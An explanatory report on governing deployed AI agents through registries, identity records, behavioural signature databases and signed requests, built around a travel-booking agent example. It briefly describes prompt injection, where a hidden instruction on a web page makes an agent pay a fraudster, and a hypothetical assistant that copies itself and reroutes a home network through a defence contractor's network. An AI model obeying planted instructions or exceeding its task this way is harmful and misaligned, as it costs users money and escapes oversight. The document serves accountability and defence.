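# Agent registries and behavioural signature databases for governing deployed AI agents

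## What agent registries and signature databases are for

An agent registry is a maintained list of AI agents in use that records what each one is and who is responsible for it. A behavioural signature database is a shared collection of behaviour patterns that people can use to recognise an agent, or a kind of misconduct, whether or not anyone has declared the agent. The two complement each other because neither covers every agent that a regulator or company encounters. Some operators will not register their agents, and a registered agent can still go wrong.

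### The agent and who stands behind it

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions through tools, websites or other programs with limited human direction. A language model alone produces text or code on request, and a person decides what to do with it. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) likens the model to a copilot and the agent to an autopilot. Its opening example is Operator, OpenAI's first agent, released in January 2025, which typed, clicked and scrolled in a web browser to order groceries, reserve restaurant tables and book flights. A model with a few tools differs from an agent by degree. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats a system as more agentic the more directly it acts in the world, the longer-term its goals are and the less a person spells out the steps.

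A travel company might offer its customers a booking agent built on a model that it pays another firm to use. The company's programmers write a harness, the software that turns the model into an agent by giving it tools, memory and instructions. The harness contains standing instructions (stay within the customer's budget, ask before paying), a connection to airline and hotel websites, a payment tool and a memory of the customer's past trips. A customer types that she must be in Lisbon by Tuesday for under 300 euros. The harness passes her request to the model, which returns a next step, such as a flight search. The harness runs the search and sends the results back to the model. This cycle repeats until the ticket is booked or the customer stops it.

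The same model in a different harness would be a different agent, such as one that answers complaints or writes code. A company can also replace the model and keep the product's name. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 widely used agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found that nine explicitly let the customer choose among models from several providers.

A developer is an organisation that builds the model or the agent. The booking agent has two developers, the firm that trained the model and the travel company that wrote the harness. A deployer is the person or organisation that runs an agent, for itself or for users, which here is also the travel company. If a hotel chain licensed the booking agent and ran it for its own guests, the hotel chain would be the deployer. A hobbyist who runs an agent on a home computer is also a deployer. The distinction matters because no single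 party sees everything. For example, the software company HubSpot's Breeze product lets businesses assemble their own agents. Staufer and colleagues point out that HubSpot cannot anticipate every use of such an agent, while the business cannot inspect the underlying model.

The last term is the instance, one running copy of an agent with its own user and history of interaction. If ten thousand customers are using the booking agent at once, there are ten thousand instances. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) explains why it is useful to tell them apart. A user's instructions, an attacker or a malfunction can make one instance behave differently from the rest. Suppose a fraudster hides an instruction on a hotel's web page for visiting agents to send their payments to another account. The instance that opens the page pays the fraudster. The others have the same weakness but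 go on booking rooms as usual because they have not opened the page.

### Three records

An identifier is a unique string that refers to one agent or one instance. A hotel that receives an identifier with a booking will find it of little use unless an identity record links it to other information, such as the agent's deployer, permissions and past incidents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls for identifiers that distinguish individual instances as well as models or types of agent, so that investigators can attribute an action to one of many otherwise identical copies.

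An agent registry is a maintained collection of identity records that others can consult. It need not be public or belong to a state. For example, *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide to agents for small and medium-sized companies, lists an agent register among the minimum controls such a company should keep for itself.

| Record | What people can learn from it | With the booking agent |
|---|---|---|
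| Agent registry | Which agents deployers have declared, and what they declared about them | A regulator looks up the travel company and finds its agent, the model underneath and a contact |
| Identity record | Which declared agent or instance took a particular action | A hotel traces a false booking to one instance |
| Signature database | Which undeclared agent is probably acting, or that some agent is misbehaving | An airline compares an unlabelled visitor's clicks and timing with stored patterns |

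A behavioural signature is a recorded pattern of actions that people use for recognition. There are two kinds, with different uses. One kind, the fingerprint, identifies which model, harness or agent is acting. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolls, keypresses and pauses of agents on web pages and trained a program to identify the model behind them. It scored up to 96% when all the agents shared one harness. A fingerprint is specific to a combination of model and harness, so a new harness requires a new recording. An airline with the right fingerprint on file might conclude that a visitor with an ordinary-looking browser is the travel company's agent, but the fingerprint wouldn't show whether the agent was doing any harm.

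An indicator of behaviour suggests that an agent is acting outside its task or authority. For example, if a customer asks for a different seat and the booking agent starts copying the airline's passenger list, an analyst can raise the alarm without knowing whose agent it is. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such indicators with the evidence that security staff traditionally look for, such as known malicious files and suspicious network addresses. An agent that misuses tools it has permission to use may leave no such evidence, so the analyst has to judge whether its authorised actions are in proportion to the task.

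Designers of agent registries and signature databases borrow from aircraft registration and antivirus software. A tail number links an individual aircraft to its incident and maintenance history, and proposed identity records would do the same for agents. Antivirus scanners check each new file against signatures, which are recorded traits of known malicious programs. A behavioural signature database would apply that method to agents' patterns of action.

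### What people need to find out

Suppose a hotel finds two hundred bookings in its reservation system for rooms that no guest wants. The manager has to reach someone who can stop whatever is making them, and may later need someone to bill. The hotel's logs may show only visits from what appear to be normal browsers. For 21 of the 30 agents in their index, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they are dealing with an AI.

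*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that the first question after any such harm is "Which AI Did It?" and illustrates the difficulty with a hypothetical case set in 2030. A householder lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, agents built on other companies' models join in, and the home network begins to run through a defence contractor's network. When investigators arrive three months later, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that authorised the routing. The paper calls tying every action to a responsible human "thin" identification, and compares it to the rules requiring banks to establish who their customers are. "Thick" identification, which means telling agents apart as actors with goals of their own, is a much larger undertaking. Ordinary agent registries are meant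 to provide thin identification.

With records in place, people can trace harm by an agent to a person in a few steps. In their paper on visibility, Chan and colleagues give the example of a regulator who hears from several people that an agent is running a financial scam. The agent's transactions carry an identifier, which the regulator matches to the information on file. The regulator then asks the deployer to investigate the agent or shut it down. The hotel could reach the travel company in the same way.

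Sometimes investigators won't be able to trace an agent to a principal, the person or firm it acts for. An abstract by Seán Boddy and colleagues, in Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026), describes harmful agents whose principal is hidden and others that have none. In those cases, investigators have only the agent's behaviour as evidence.

Once the hotel has found its contact, someone has to establish which other agents share the fault. If the cause is what one customer typed, only that instance is affected. If it is the harness, every instance of the booking agent has the fault. If it is the model, agents at unrelated companies may have it too, so a flaw that first appears in false hotel bookings could also affect a bank's customer service agent. Chan and colleagues warned in the visibility paper that agents with a common component could share weaknesses.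 Their warning has since gained some force, because nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues indexed depend on three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini.

A manufacturer that finds a fault in a product uses serial numbers to recall the affected units. The equivalent for agents is an advisory, a notice to deployers or the public that a named agent, model or version has a known fault, with the action to take. Sending an advisory to the right people requires a registry that can be searched by model and version, and records of past incidents at a useful level of detail. "IDs for AI Systems", by Chan and colleagues, lists incidents involving one instance, one user's instances, one dated version of a system, or all its versions. A search could also combine criteria, such as every incident that involved hospitals and a particular version of GPT-4.

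Regulators also want to know, before anything goes wrong, how many agents work in a given sector. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, published by the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for communications technology, described information on the deployment of agents as "not well developed" (ITU, 2025). Most of the existing figures come from surveys of companies. In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above a billion dollars said they were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, *The state of AI in 2026*, 2026). Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. These figures measure how many organisations are scaling agents, so one with three agents counts the same as one with three thousand, and they don't show what the agents do.

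Companies may also struggle to answer a more exact question. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reported that 68% of the organisations it surveyed cannot clearly distinguish human activity from agent activity. *The Integrator Advantage* cites this figure in arguing that agents should have their own identities.

Counting agents matters because some harms are visible only in the aggregate. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that screens job applicants, interviews them and decides whom to hire. A bias in its choices may be hard to see without data from hundreds of employers. They also suggest that statistics from agent identifiers could show governments and the public how widely agents are used in high-risk work. Someone would first have to decide whether to count products or instances, since the booking agent is one product running as ten thousand instances.

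### Where the idea came from

Much of the present discussion goes back to two 2024 papers, "Visibility into AI Agents" and "IDs for AI Systems", written when agents often failed at simple tasks. Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford was the lead author of both. "Visibility into AI Agents" covered identifiers, monitoring of agents while they work, and logs for use after an incident. It also proposed attaching an "agent card" to the identifier, with information about the underlying system, the particular instance and the people involved. It did not press for immediate adoption. "IDs for AI Systems" focused on the instance and recommended limited trials, above all where agents handle money or contact real people. It also recommended that services still admit agents without IDs, though perhaps with limits on how fast they may act.

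By 2026 others had expanded the identifier into something closer to an entry in a company register. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) summarises a two-level registration scheme by Werbach, modelled on corporate law. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration also records its function, the responsible deployer, the data it may use and how autonomous it is, and offers the deployer legal protections to encourage registration.

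Staufer and colleagues compiled their index of agents without waiting for declarations, using public documents and letters to the companies. Four of the 30 companies sent substantive comments. The index, first published in 2024 and since updated, lists 45 pieces of information for each agent. It covers well-known products, so readers can use it to look up which agent a given product contains, but not to identify which instance made a booking.

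Signature databases came later, from security research. Lugoloobi and colleagues are mainly concerned that a hostile website could identify a model and choose an attack to suit it, but they also mention a fingerprint database to which a site's operator could add each unfamiliar agent. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists in security, investigations and AI, and proposed a repository of the traces that agents leave when they set up websites and servers, such as a preference for certain domain names, use of the same default cloud provider, and odd language habits.

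Legislators took up both halves of the idea in 2026. *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (CBS News, 2026) covers Senator Mark Warner's plan for a federal registry of trusted agents. In September, after autonomous agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler proposed a bill on agent security (Sabin, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*, 2026). It seeks national standards for identifying, monitoring and shutting down dangerous agents inside government and company networks (IANS, *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*, 2026). Estonia's government focused on declared agents instead, and on 12 November its cabinet approved a bill for a code that links a person to the software acting for them (Teige, *Estonia’s Code for AI*, 2026).

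## Deciding which agents to register and what to record

The designer of an agent registry first has to decide whether each entry stands for a model, a product, one deployer's agent or an instance. That choice determines how many entries there will be and what people can learn from them. The designer then has to choose a threshold for including an agent and which facts to record about it.

### What one entry stands for

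A registry of models would be short, because a few companies train the models inside most agents. Regulators could use it to warn every business that depends on a faulty model. But the hotel with two hundred false bookings couldn't use it to find the travel company, since thousands of businesses might use the same model.

Products are more numerous, and Staufer and colleagues mention one website, AIAgentsList.com, that lists over 600. A registry of products suits buyers who want to compare features, and outside researchers can compile one from public documents. However, one business might set up a product to answer sales enquiries while another sets up the same product to screen job applicants. To find out who is accountable for an agent's actions, people need an entry for the deployed agent, meaning a product as one deployer has set it up.

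Investigators who want to attribute a particular action need to identify the instance. In "IDs for AI Systems", Chan and colleagues define an instance by its initial user and its context window, the text the model can take into account at one time. A continuous chat session is one instance. If the user regenerates a reply and continues from the new version, that branch is another. They draw the line there because earlier events in a session can affect what the agent does next, but events in another customer's session can't, unless the two sessions interact or share something such as a bank account. The booking agent doesn't fit this definition neatly, because it remembers a customer's past trips between sessions. The paper's appendix allows for this by counting the whole history of interaction, which can include those memories.

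Agents that start other agents are hard to register under any of these units. Chan and colleagues imagine a user who sets an agent to make scam phone calls. The agent starts sub-agents with several deployers, and each sub-agent calls its own victims. Entries for models, products or deployed agents would not connect the calls. If each sub-agent carried an identifier that linked to its parent's, the police could trace the calls back to the first agent and its user. But a determined user can break the link by pasting instructions into a new instance by hand. A user can also combine two companies' agents in their own software, and neither company would see the connection.

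A change of model causes a different problem. If the travel company replaces the booking agent's model, the product's entry will still look correct even though the agent may behave differently. Chan and colleagues would give the system a new identifier whenever the underlying model is changed or fine-tuned (trained further on new data). Applied strictly, that rule would separate an agent from its incident history at every update. The designer can avoid this by keeping one identifier for the agent and numbering its versions. Some products have no single model to record. Staufer and colleagues' sample entry for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lists the model as any Claude model, with a default that depends on the customer's subscription. For an agent like that, the deployer has to record the model separately for each instance.

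An agent that checks one price and stops after ten seconds doesn't run long enough for an official to review an application, but its deployer's software can issue an identifier automatically when the instance starts. Chan and colleagues suggest an identifier with two parts, one for the system and one for the instance. The registry would then need to hold only the system part, while the deployer kept a log of the instances. If a hotel received such an identifier with a booking and could confirm that it was genuine, it would use the system part to find the travel company that deployed the agent. The travel company would then use the instance part to find the customer's session, provided it had kept the log.

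Nobody can reliably register an agent that someone runs at home on downloadable weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The model may have a registry entry, but its developer can't see the copy on the home computer. Chan and colleagues leave the details to future work and point to Let's Encrypt, a service that automated the issuing of the certificates websites use to prove their identity. A similar service could let home software request an identifier. Home users without an identifier might lose access to websites that require one, or have to use a company's agent instead. Scammers have no reason to use such a service, though honest hobbyists probably would.

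The deployed agent makes the best main entry because each one has a deployer who can answer questions about it and switch it off. The entry can list the model and harness as parts with version numbers, so someone can search for every agent that contains a faulty part. Records of individual instances can stay in the deployers' own logs.

### Which agents to include

If every deployed agent needed an entry, the registry would fill up with calendar assistants and students' projects. Chan and colleagues argue against a universal requirement because identifiers burden deployers and create privacy risks for users. The registry's designer can instead set a threshold based on how risky an agent's intended use is, what it has permission to do, or how widely people use it.

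The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. *AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) summarises the high-risk tier as including systems for hiring, credit assessment, biometric identification and the management of critical infrastructure. Sorting by risk concentrates effort on the decisions that can hurt people most. But risk depends on use, and a deployer can change the use without changing the software. A business might build an agent to sort sales enquiries, then use it to sort job applications. Nothing in the product would show that it had moved into the high-risk tier. The tier would also probably exclude a booking agent, even though it spends customers' money.

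A threshold based on permission to handle money or contact people, the two areas that Chan and colleagues put first, would include the booking agent as soon as the travel company connected the payment tool. An auditor can check these permissions in the harness's settings. General-purpose tools complicate the test. Anthropic advertises Claude Code for programming, but it can edit files, run commands and connect to other software, so Staufer and colleagues counted it as a general-purpose agent. An agent that can run any command may be able to send an email or make a payment if it finds the right password. The test therefore has to cover everything the agent can reach with its tools, whatever the deployer intends. It should also assume the most permissive setting, because a user can let Claude Code edit files and run commands without asking first.

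The AI Agent Index gives an idea of how a threshold based on scale would work. Staufer and colleagues required a product to pass at least one of three tests:

- at least 10,000 searches, or 20,000 stars on GitHub, the site where programmers share code;
- a developer worth at least a billion dollars;
- a developer that belongs to one of several industry safety initiatives or appears in an earlier transparency index.

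Anyone can look these figures up without the company's help, but they measure prominence rather than scale. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that people may not search by name for an agent inside a larger product, and that business agents attract fewer searches than consumer ones. The number of users or transactions would be a better measure of scale, but only the deployer knows it. A threshold based on either number would still miss an agent that one criminal uses to defraud pensioners.

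A registry also needs a working test of what counts as an agent. For their index, Staufer and colleagues looked for systems that could take a high-level goal, make at least three tool calls on their own, choose their tools, change things on a computer and adapt to a range of related tasks. A regulator could borrow most of this, although a developer might avoid the tool-call threshold by dividing a task into shorter ones. It would be a mistake to copy the index's restriction to general-purpose agents, which excludes specialised ones such as agents for legal analysis and would also exclude the booking agent.

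An agent's permissions are the most practical basis for requiring registration, because the deployer knows them from the first day and an auditor can verify them. Risk is more useful for deciding how much the deployer must record. In a two-level scheme such as Werbach's basic and standard registration, the booking agent might need only a short entry, while an agent that screens job applicants would need a full one.

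### What to record and who can supply it

Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest attaching three things to an identifier: a document describing the system, a database of its incidents, and links to any agents that it started or that started it. A registry used to assign responsibility needs more than this, and often no single party has all the information. OpenAI can describe both the model and the harness of ChatGPT Agent because it built them, but the travel company has to get details of its model from the firm that trained it.

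| Field | Who can supply it | Who can check it | What triggers an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountable person | Deployer | Registry staff, using company records | New owner or new person in the job |
| Model and version | Model developer, through the deployer | Model developer, using its own logs | Any change of model, including fine-tuning |
| Harness and version | Developer of the harness | Auditor with access to the software | New release or new standing instructions |
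| Tools and permissions | Deployer | Auditor, using settings and logs | New tool, account or spending limit |
| Purpose | Deployer | Regulator, using logs and complaints | New task or new group of users |
| Parent agent | Deployer of either agent | The other deployer | Start of a sub-agent |
| Evaluations | Developer or outside tester | A second tester, by repeating some tests | New results, or a change to the model, harness or tools |
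| Incidents | Deployer, users and people harmed | Investigator | New report or finding |
| Shutdown contact | Deployer | Registry staff, by calling the number | New staff, number or hosting company |

When one company builds on another's agent, Chan and colleagues recommend that its entry link to the existing one instead of copying it. If the hotel chain licensed the travel company's booking agent, the hotel chain's entry would list its own contact and permissions and link to the travel company's entry for the harness. Anyone who looked up either entry would then see the travel company's corrections.

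The model version is the field most likely to go out of date. Chan and colleagues found that OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 by April 2024 without updating the document that described the system. If a harness requests a model by a general name, the model's developer can switch that name to a newer version, and the deployer may not notice.

Bandara and colleagues propose a conceptual framework for a system that reads the logs companies already keep of their AI software, which show which model ran and which program called it. The system would add any logged AI software that was missing from the company's inventory. It can find only software that someone has connected to the logs, so an employee's use of a model through a personal account might never appear. For agents that do appear in the logs, the system would be more reliable than asking staff to remember every update.

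Evaluations need particular care because each result applies to one combination of model, harness and tools. Staufer and colleagues generally did not accept a test of the model alone as a test of the agent, since planning, tools and memory also affect what an agent does. When the travel company changes the model, the old results should stay in the entry with the versions they refer to, although they no longer show how safe the current agent is.

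An empty field can also mislead, because a blank under "incidents" might mean that there were none or that nobody tracked them. Staufer and colleagues avoided this by using three labels: "None" where they had confirmed that something did not exist, "None found" where they could find no public information, and "Not applicable". A registry could use the same labels and add the date the deployer last confirmed each one.

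The entry should record the shutdown contact's phone number and what the contact can stop. Twenty of the 30 products in the index had a documented way to pause or stop the agent, but some business platforms could only stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. A night-shift employee with only those options might hesitate to cut off ten thousand customers because of one faulty instance.

### A complete entry for the booking agent

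Here is how the travel company might fill in its entry, with invented details. It includes the hidden-instruction fraud from the earlier example.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | EX-0417, version 12 |
| Accountable person | Head of online sales, Example Travel Ltd (deployer) |
| Model and version | Model M, release of 9 September 2026, from Example Models Inc. |
| Harness and version | 4.2, by Example Travel Ltd |
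| Tools and permissions | Searches airline and hotel websites; reads the customer's past trips; pays up to €2,000 per booking after the customer confirms; cannot issue refunds |
| Purpose | Booking flights and hotel rooms for individual customers |
| Parent agent | None; may start up to five search agents, which cannot pay |
| Evaluations | October 2026, outside tester, harness 4.2 with the September model: 200 web pages with hidden instructions, 4 wrong payments |
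| Incidents | 14 August 2026, harness 4.1: one instance paid a fraudster after reading a hidden instruction; harness 4.2 pays only accounts on an approved list |
| Shutdown contact | Operations desk, 24 hours a day; can stop one instance or the whole agent |
| Last confirmed | 2 November 2026 |

The search agents have no entries of their own. Each exists for a few seconds, and the travel company's log links it to the instance that started it. That is enough for an investigator as long as the search agents run on the travel company's system. If the booking agent used another company's agent to search for flights, that company would need its own entry, and both companies would have to log the connection.

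Suppose Example Models replaces Model M on 10 November. The travel company must create version 13 of the entry with the new model and mark the October evaluation as a test of the earlier combination until the tester repeats it. It should not overwrite version 12, because a hotel that discovers a false booking from 5 November needs to know which model, permissions and contact were in place that day.

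### What existing registries leave out

Technology companies have already built several registries for agents, mostly to help software find other software. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compared five designs on security, authentication, scalability and ease of maintenance, but not on whether an injured party could find out who was responsible. The paper recommends a move towards distributed registries like AGNTCY and NANDA, but some of the researchers helped to create those two designs.

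The MCP Registry is a central catalogue for the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Twenty of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index support the standard. The registry lists the programs, called servers, that provide these tools, so a reader could find a flight-search tool in it but not the booking agent that uses the tool. According to the protocol's documentation, each entry gives the server's name, its location and instructions for running it. The registry confirms that the publisher controls the GitHub account or web domain in the server's name, but leaves security scanning to others.

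The Model Context Protocol project launched its registry as a preview in September 2025, with no guarantee that the data would last (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The documentation still describes the registry as a preview and warns of possible data resets, which would be a serious fault in a record that investigators relied on. However, its versioning rule is what an accountability registry needs. To change an entry, a publisher must submit a new version, and the documentation describes published versions as immutable. Publishers also can't currently delete a server's entry, though the registry's maintainers can take down spam and malicious servers.

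Google published the Agent2Agent (A2A) standard in April 2025 so that one company's agent could delegate work to another's. Each agent has an "Agent Card", a file at a fixed address on its own website. The card gives the agent's identity, skills, web address and authentication method. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reports that version 1.0 became final on 12 March 2026 and that the project moved in August to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts the Model Context Protocol. Six of the 30 indexed products support A2A, all of them business platforms.

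The designers of A2A assumed that an agent's model, tools and memory would stay hidden from the other party. Accordingly, the software company Storyteq tells developers in its documentation not to look for tools, permissions or the choice of model in an agent card. Google Cloud's list of top-level fields for an older version of the card includes the provider but no parent agent, incidents or shutdown contact. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* describes a trimmed version that omits even the provider and keeps only the name, description, connection details, version and skills.

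The A2A version number is also a poor guide to changes in behaviour. The specification.website reference page *A2A agent cards* advises developers to issue a new version when they change an agent's skills, addresses or capabilities. A new model isn't on that list, so the travel company could replace the booking agent's model without changing its card.

AGNTCY's directory spreads its records over many computers. Singh and colleagues describe records that list an agent's skills and the models, tools and data it depends on, which makes them more informative than an A2A card. The system computes each record's name from its contents, so any edit produces a new name and nobody can alter a record unnoticed. NANDA uses an index record of 120 bytes or less that points to a longer file about the agent. Outside bodies can sign claims in that file, including audit results, and withdraw them later. An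 evaluator could therefore publish the booking agent's test results in a form that the travel company couldn't edit.

Microsoft Entra Agent ID is a directory for a company's administrators. It automatically lists agents that staff create in Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Azure AI Foundry, so registration doesn't depend on employees remembering to do it. Administrators can control the agents' access with the tools they already use for employees' accounts. In 2025 Singh and colleagues could not assess Entra Agent ID's security in any detail because the technical documentation was not yet available.

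The table below compares the five designs against the fields that the booking agent's entry needed. Its information on AGNTCY, Entra Agent ID and NANDA comes from a 2025 account by Singh and colleagues, so it may omit fields the developers have added since then.

| Design | Main purpose | Most useful for accountability | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Registry | Finding and installing tools | Verified publisher name; fixed versions | The agent itself and its deployer |
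| A2A Agent Card | Delegating work between agents | Provider's name, in the full card | Model, permissions, parent agent, incidents, shutdown contact |
| AGNTCY | Finding agents by skill | Models and tools the agent needs; tamper-evident records | Accountable person, incidents, shutdown contact |
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | Controlling access inside a company | Automatic listing of some agents | Evaluations, incidents, access for people outside the company |
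| NANDA | Finding agents and verifying claims about them | Signed audit results | Accountable person, incidents, shutdown contact |

Cloud companies have since released registries for their business customers. Google Cloud's *Agent Registry release notes* (2026) describe a product that stores details of agents and tool servers and accepts A2A 1.0 cards. Amazon's cloud business made its Agent Registry generally available on 31 August 2026, according to the software vendor Atlan. Atlan describes such registries as catalogues of each agent's identity, owner, version and approval status. The owner and approval fields bring these registries closer to what a regulator needs. But the company that deploys an agent also decides whether to approve it, and a hotel with a complaint would still have to find out which company deployed the agent before anyone could look up its entry.

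Most of the missing fields would be easy to add. A shutdown contact, for example, is one line of text. Persuading deployers to provide the contact and keep it accurate is harder, because software can find a flight-search agent just as well without it.

### What researchers can find without a duty to disclose

Staufer and colleagues tested how much outsiders can learn when companies have no obligation to tell them. They used AI research tools to list 95 candidates, consulted two experts on Chinese products and applied their inclusion criteria. This left 30 products: 12 chat applications, 5 agents that work mainly in a browser or directly on a device, and 13 platforms for automating business tasks.

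Seven of the researchers then filled in the 45 fields for each product. Each researcher handled the same fields for every product, to keep the standard consistent. At least one other researcher reviewed each answer, and the team resolved 37 discrepancies by discussion. They also had a language model search for errors and checked its suggestions by hand. They did not test the agents. The companies had four weeks to send corrections, and 23% responded in some form.

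The researchers found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields, or 17%. The share was much higher for the eight fields on safety, which cover matters such as test results, containment and known incidents. These were empty in 135 of 240 cases, or 56%. They were empty most often for business platforms (66%), followed by browser agents (60%) and chat applications (44%). Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight, while the products from Moonshot AI and Manus had information in just one.

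| Safety information | Products, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Safety document about the agent itself, not just its model | 4 |
| No published results from the company's own safety tests | 25 |
| No information on testing by outsiders | 23 |
| Known incidents or reported security concerns | 8 |

Public documents are a reasonable source for a well-known product's developer, features and price, but a poor one for its evaluations. Companies that publish no test results may have skipped the tests or kept the results private. A legal duty to disclose would show which, because a company would have to hand over its results or admit that it had none. Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that governments may need to set structured requirements.

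For a regulator, the larger omission is the deployers. The index describes the types of customer that use each product, but not which businesses run it or how many instances there are. It also doesn't cover agents that companies use only internally, which leave even fewer public traces. Public documents would not have revealed the travel company's spending limit or the phone number of its operations desk.

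The AI Agent Index also goes out of date quickly. Its *Further Details* page describes it as a snapshot from 31 December 2025 and invites corrections. An outside team can repeat the exercise every year but may miss changes that companies make between editions.

Incidents are the only safety subject about which outsiders may know more than the company has published. Security researchers or the people affected had already revealed the problems in the index. In 2025, for example, researchers showed that malicious text on a web page could pass commands to Perplexity's Comet browser. A registry that accepted incident reports only from deployers would miss such discoveries.

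## Tying an action to its registry entry

A hotel that finds the identifier EX-0417 on a false booking can look up the entry and phone Example Travel. But anyone can type EX-0417 into a booking form, so the hotel first needs evidence that the booking came from the registered agent. The usual evidence is a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. (Digital signatures are unrelated to behavioural signatures.)

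### How someone could misuse an identifier

Chan and colleagues' "IDs for AI Systems" gives four conditions for trusting an ID, the paper's term for an identity record. The ID must reach the recipient unaltered. The named author must have created it. It must belong to the instance that presents it, and the recipient must trust the author. An attacker can break the first three conditions in different ways.

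| Threat | Example with the booking agent | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | Someone changes the shutdown contact while the ID is on its way to the hotel | An encrypted connection |
| Forged ID | A fraudster invents an ID and claims that Example Travel issued it | The author's digital signature on the ID |
| Genuine ID, wrong instance | A fraudster copies the ID from an old booking and attaches it to another agent | A cryptographic link between the ID and each message |

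A genuine ID is easy to copy because every hotel the agent visits receives it. Signing the ID doesn't prevent misuse, because a fraudster can copy the signature too, so the agent has to sign each request separately.

Chan and colleagues warn that careless reliance on IDs could lead to false accusations. If a fraudster's agent sent spam under Example Travel's ID, EX-0417, the company might have to prove its innocence. They advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive or as the only evidence. They also distinguish verifiability from accuracy, because a company can correctly sign an entry that names the wrong model.

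### One signed request

To sign messages, a company generates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it publishes. Its software combines the private key with a message to compute a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message, and the check fails if even one character has changed. The method is secure only if nobody can work out the private key from the public one. A password shared by the hotel and the travel company would be weaker evidence of who sent a message, since either of them could have used it.

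Web Bot Auth applies this method to automated visits to websites. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current version. Meunier works for Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, and Major works for Google. The document is still a draft, though a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, adopted it on 1 September 2026.

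Here is how a hotel might handle a signed request from the booking agent:

1. Example Travel publishes its public key in a file at a fixed address on its own web domain.
2. The agent's harness signs the request and adds three lines to it. They contain the signature, a list of what the signature covers, and the domain where the hotel can find the key file. The list also gives the signature's creation and expiry times.
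3. The hotel's software, or a security company that filters the hotel's traffic, fetches the key file and checks the signature. It keeps a copy of the file for later requests.
4. The hotel looks up the agent's registry entry.
5. The hotel checks for a revocation, which means that someone has withdrawn the identifier or key so that others stop accepting it.

Web Bot Auth covers only the first three steps. It identifies the agent by the address of the key file, so the hotel learns a domain name but not an entry number. Meunier and Major let an agent add lines to a request and sign them too. The harness could add a line with the entry number, EX-0417, and the instance number. The hotel would then have to check that entry EX-0417 lists the same key file. Otherwise a fraudster could publish a key on his own domain, sign a request labelled EX-0417, and pass the signature check. The booking agent's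 entry therefore needs one more field, for the address of its key file.

A separate individual proposal, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let an agent's operator publish its identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys in a standard format. A registry could copy some of its fields from this card but would still have to check them, because the operator writes the card.

The weakest permitted signature covers only the hotel's domain and the reference to the key file. Anyone who intercepted it could attach it to a different request to the same hotel until it expired. For a booking, the harness should also sign the page address, the type of request and a digest (a short code computed from the request's contents). Changing one room to two hundred would then invalidate the signature. Meunier and Major leave the digest optional because most automated visitors only fetch pages.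 They recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining Web Bot Auth* that Cloudflare suggests about a minute because it doesn't check whether someone has used a signature before.

The hotel must store each key together with the address that supplied it. If it stored keys from many companies and looked them up by key alone, a fraudster whose own key was already in the store could sign a request and name Example Travel's domain. The hotel would find the key, confirm the signature and blame Example Travel, which could neither detect nor stop the fraud. If the hotel can't reach a key file, Meunier and Major advise it to treat the request as unverified rather than invalid. A request with no signature could come from a person, an honest agent or a criminal.

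An investigator may need to repeat the check months later, after Example Travel has replaced its key. The hotel should therefore save the whole signed request, including its contents, and the public key it used for the check. A registry could help by keeping each agent's old keys and the dates they were valid.

### Withdrawing a key or an entry

If a thief copies Example Travel's private key, the company can delete the matching public key from its file and publish a new one, but hotels with a saved copy of the file will keep accepting the stolen key until that copy expires. The sample file in the Web Bot Auth draft has a lifetime of one day. Meunier and Major state that the protocol defines no revocation, so the company cannot use it to warn hotels sooner.

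Example Travel could tell hotels to keep the file for only five minutes, but its server would then have to answer many more requests. The draft tells hotels to keep using a saved key when they can't reach the file, so a server failure would not cut off the company's agents. Without that rule, an hour's outage would have the same effect as revoking the company's keys everywhere.

A registry can act faster by giving each entry a status, such as active or suspended, that hotels check before they accept a payment. For a price search, yesterday's copy of the status is good enough. The registry's designer must also decide what hotels should do when the registry is offline. Accepting every request would let a thief keep using a stolen key by forcing the registry offline, but refusing every request would mean that a technical fault stops all bookings. A reasonable compromise is to refuse only large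 payments.

The key and the entry need separate controls. If the key is stolen, Example Travel has to replace it, but the agent may be working perfectly. If the harness develops a fault, the registry may have to suspend the entry even though the key is safe. (Who should decide this, and on what evidence, is a matter for incident response.) A hotel can also cancel the agent's login to its own website, but as Chan and colleagues point out, that wouldn't stop the agent from moving on to other services.

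### Who signs requests now

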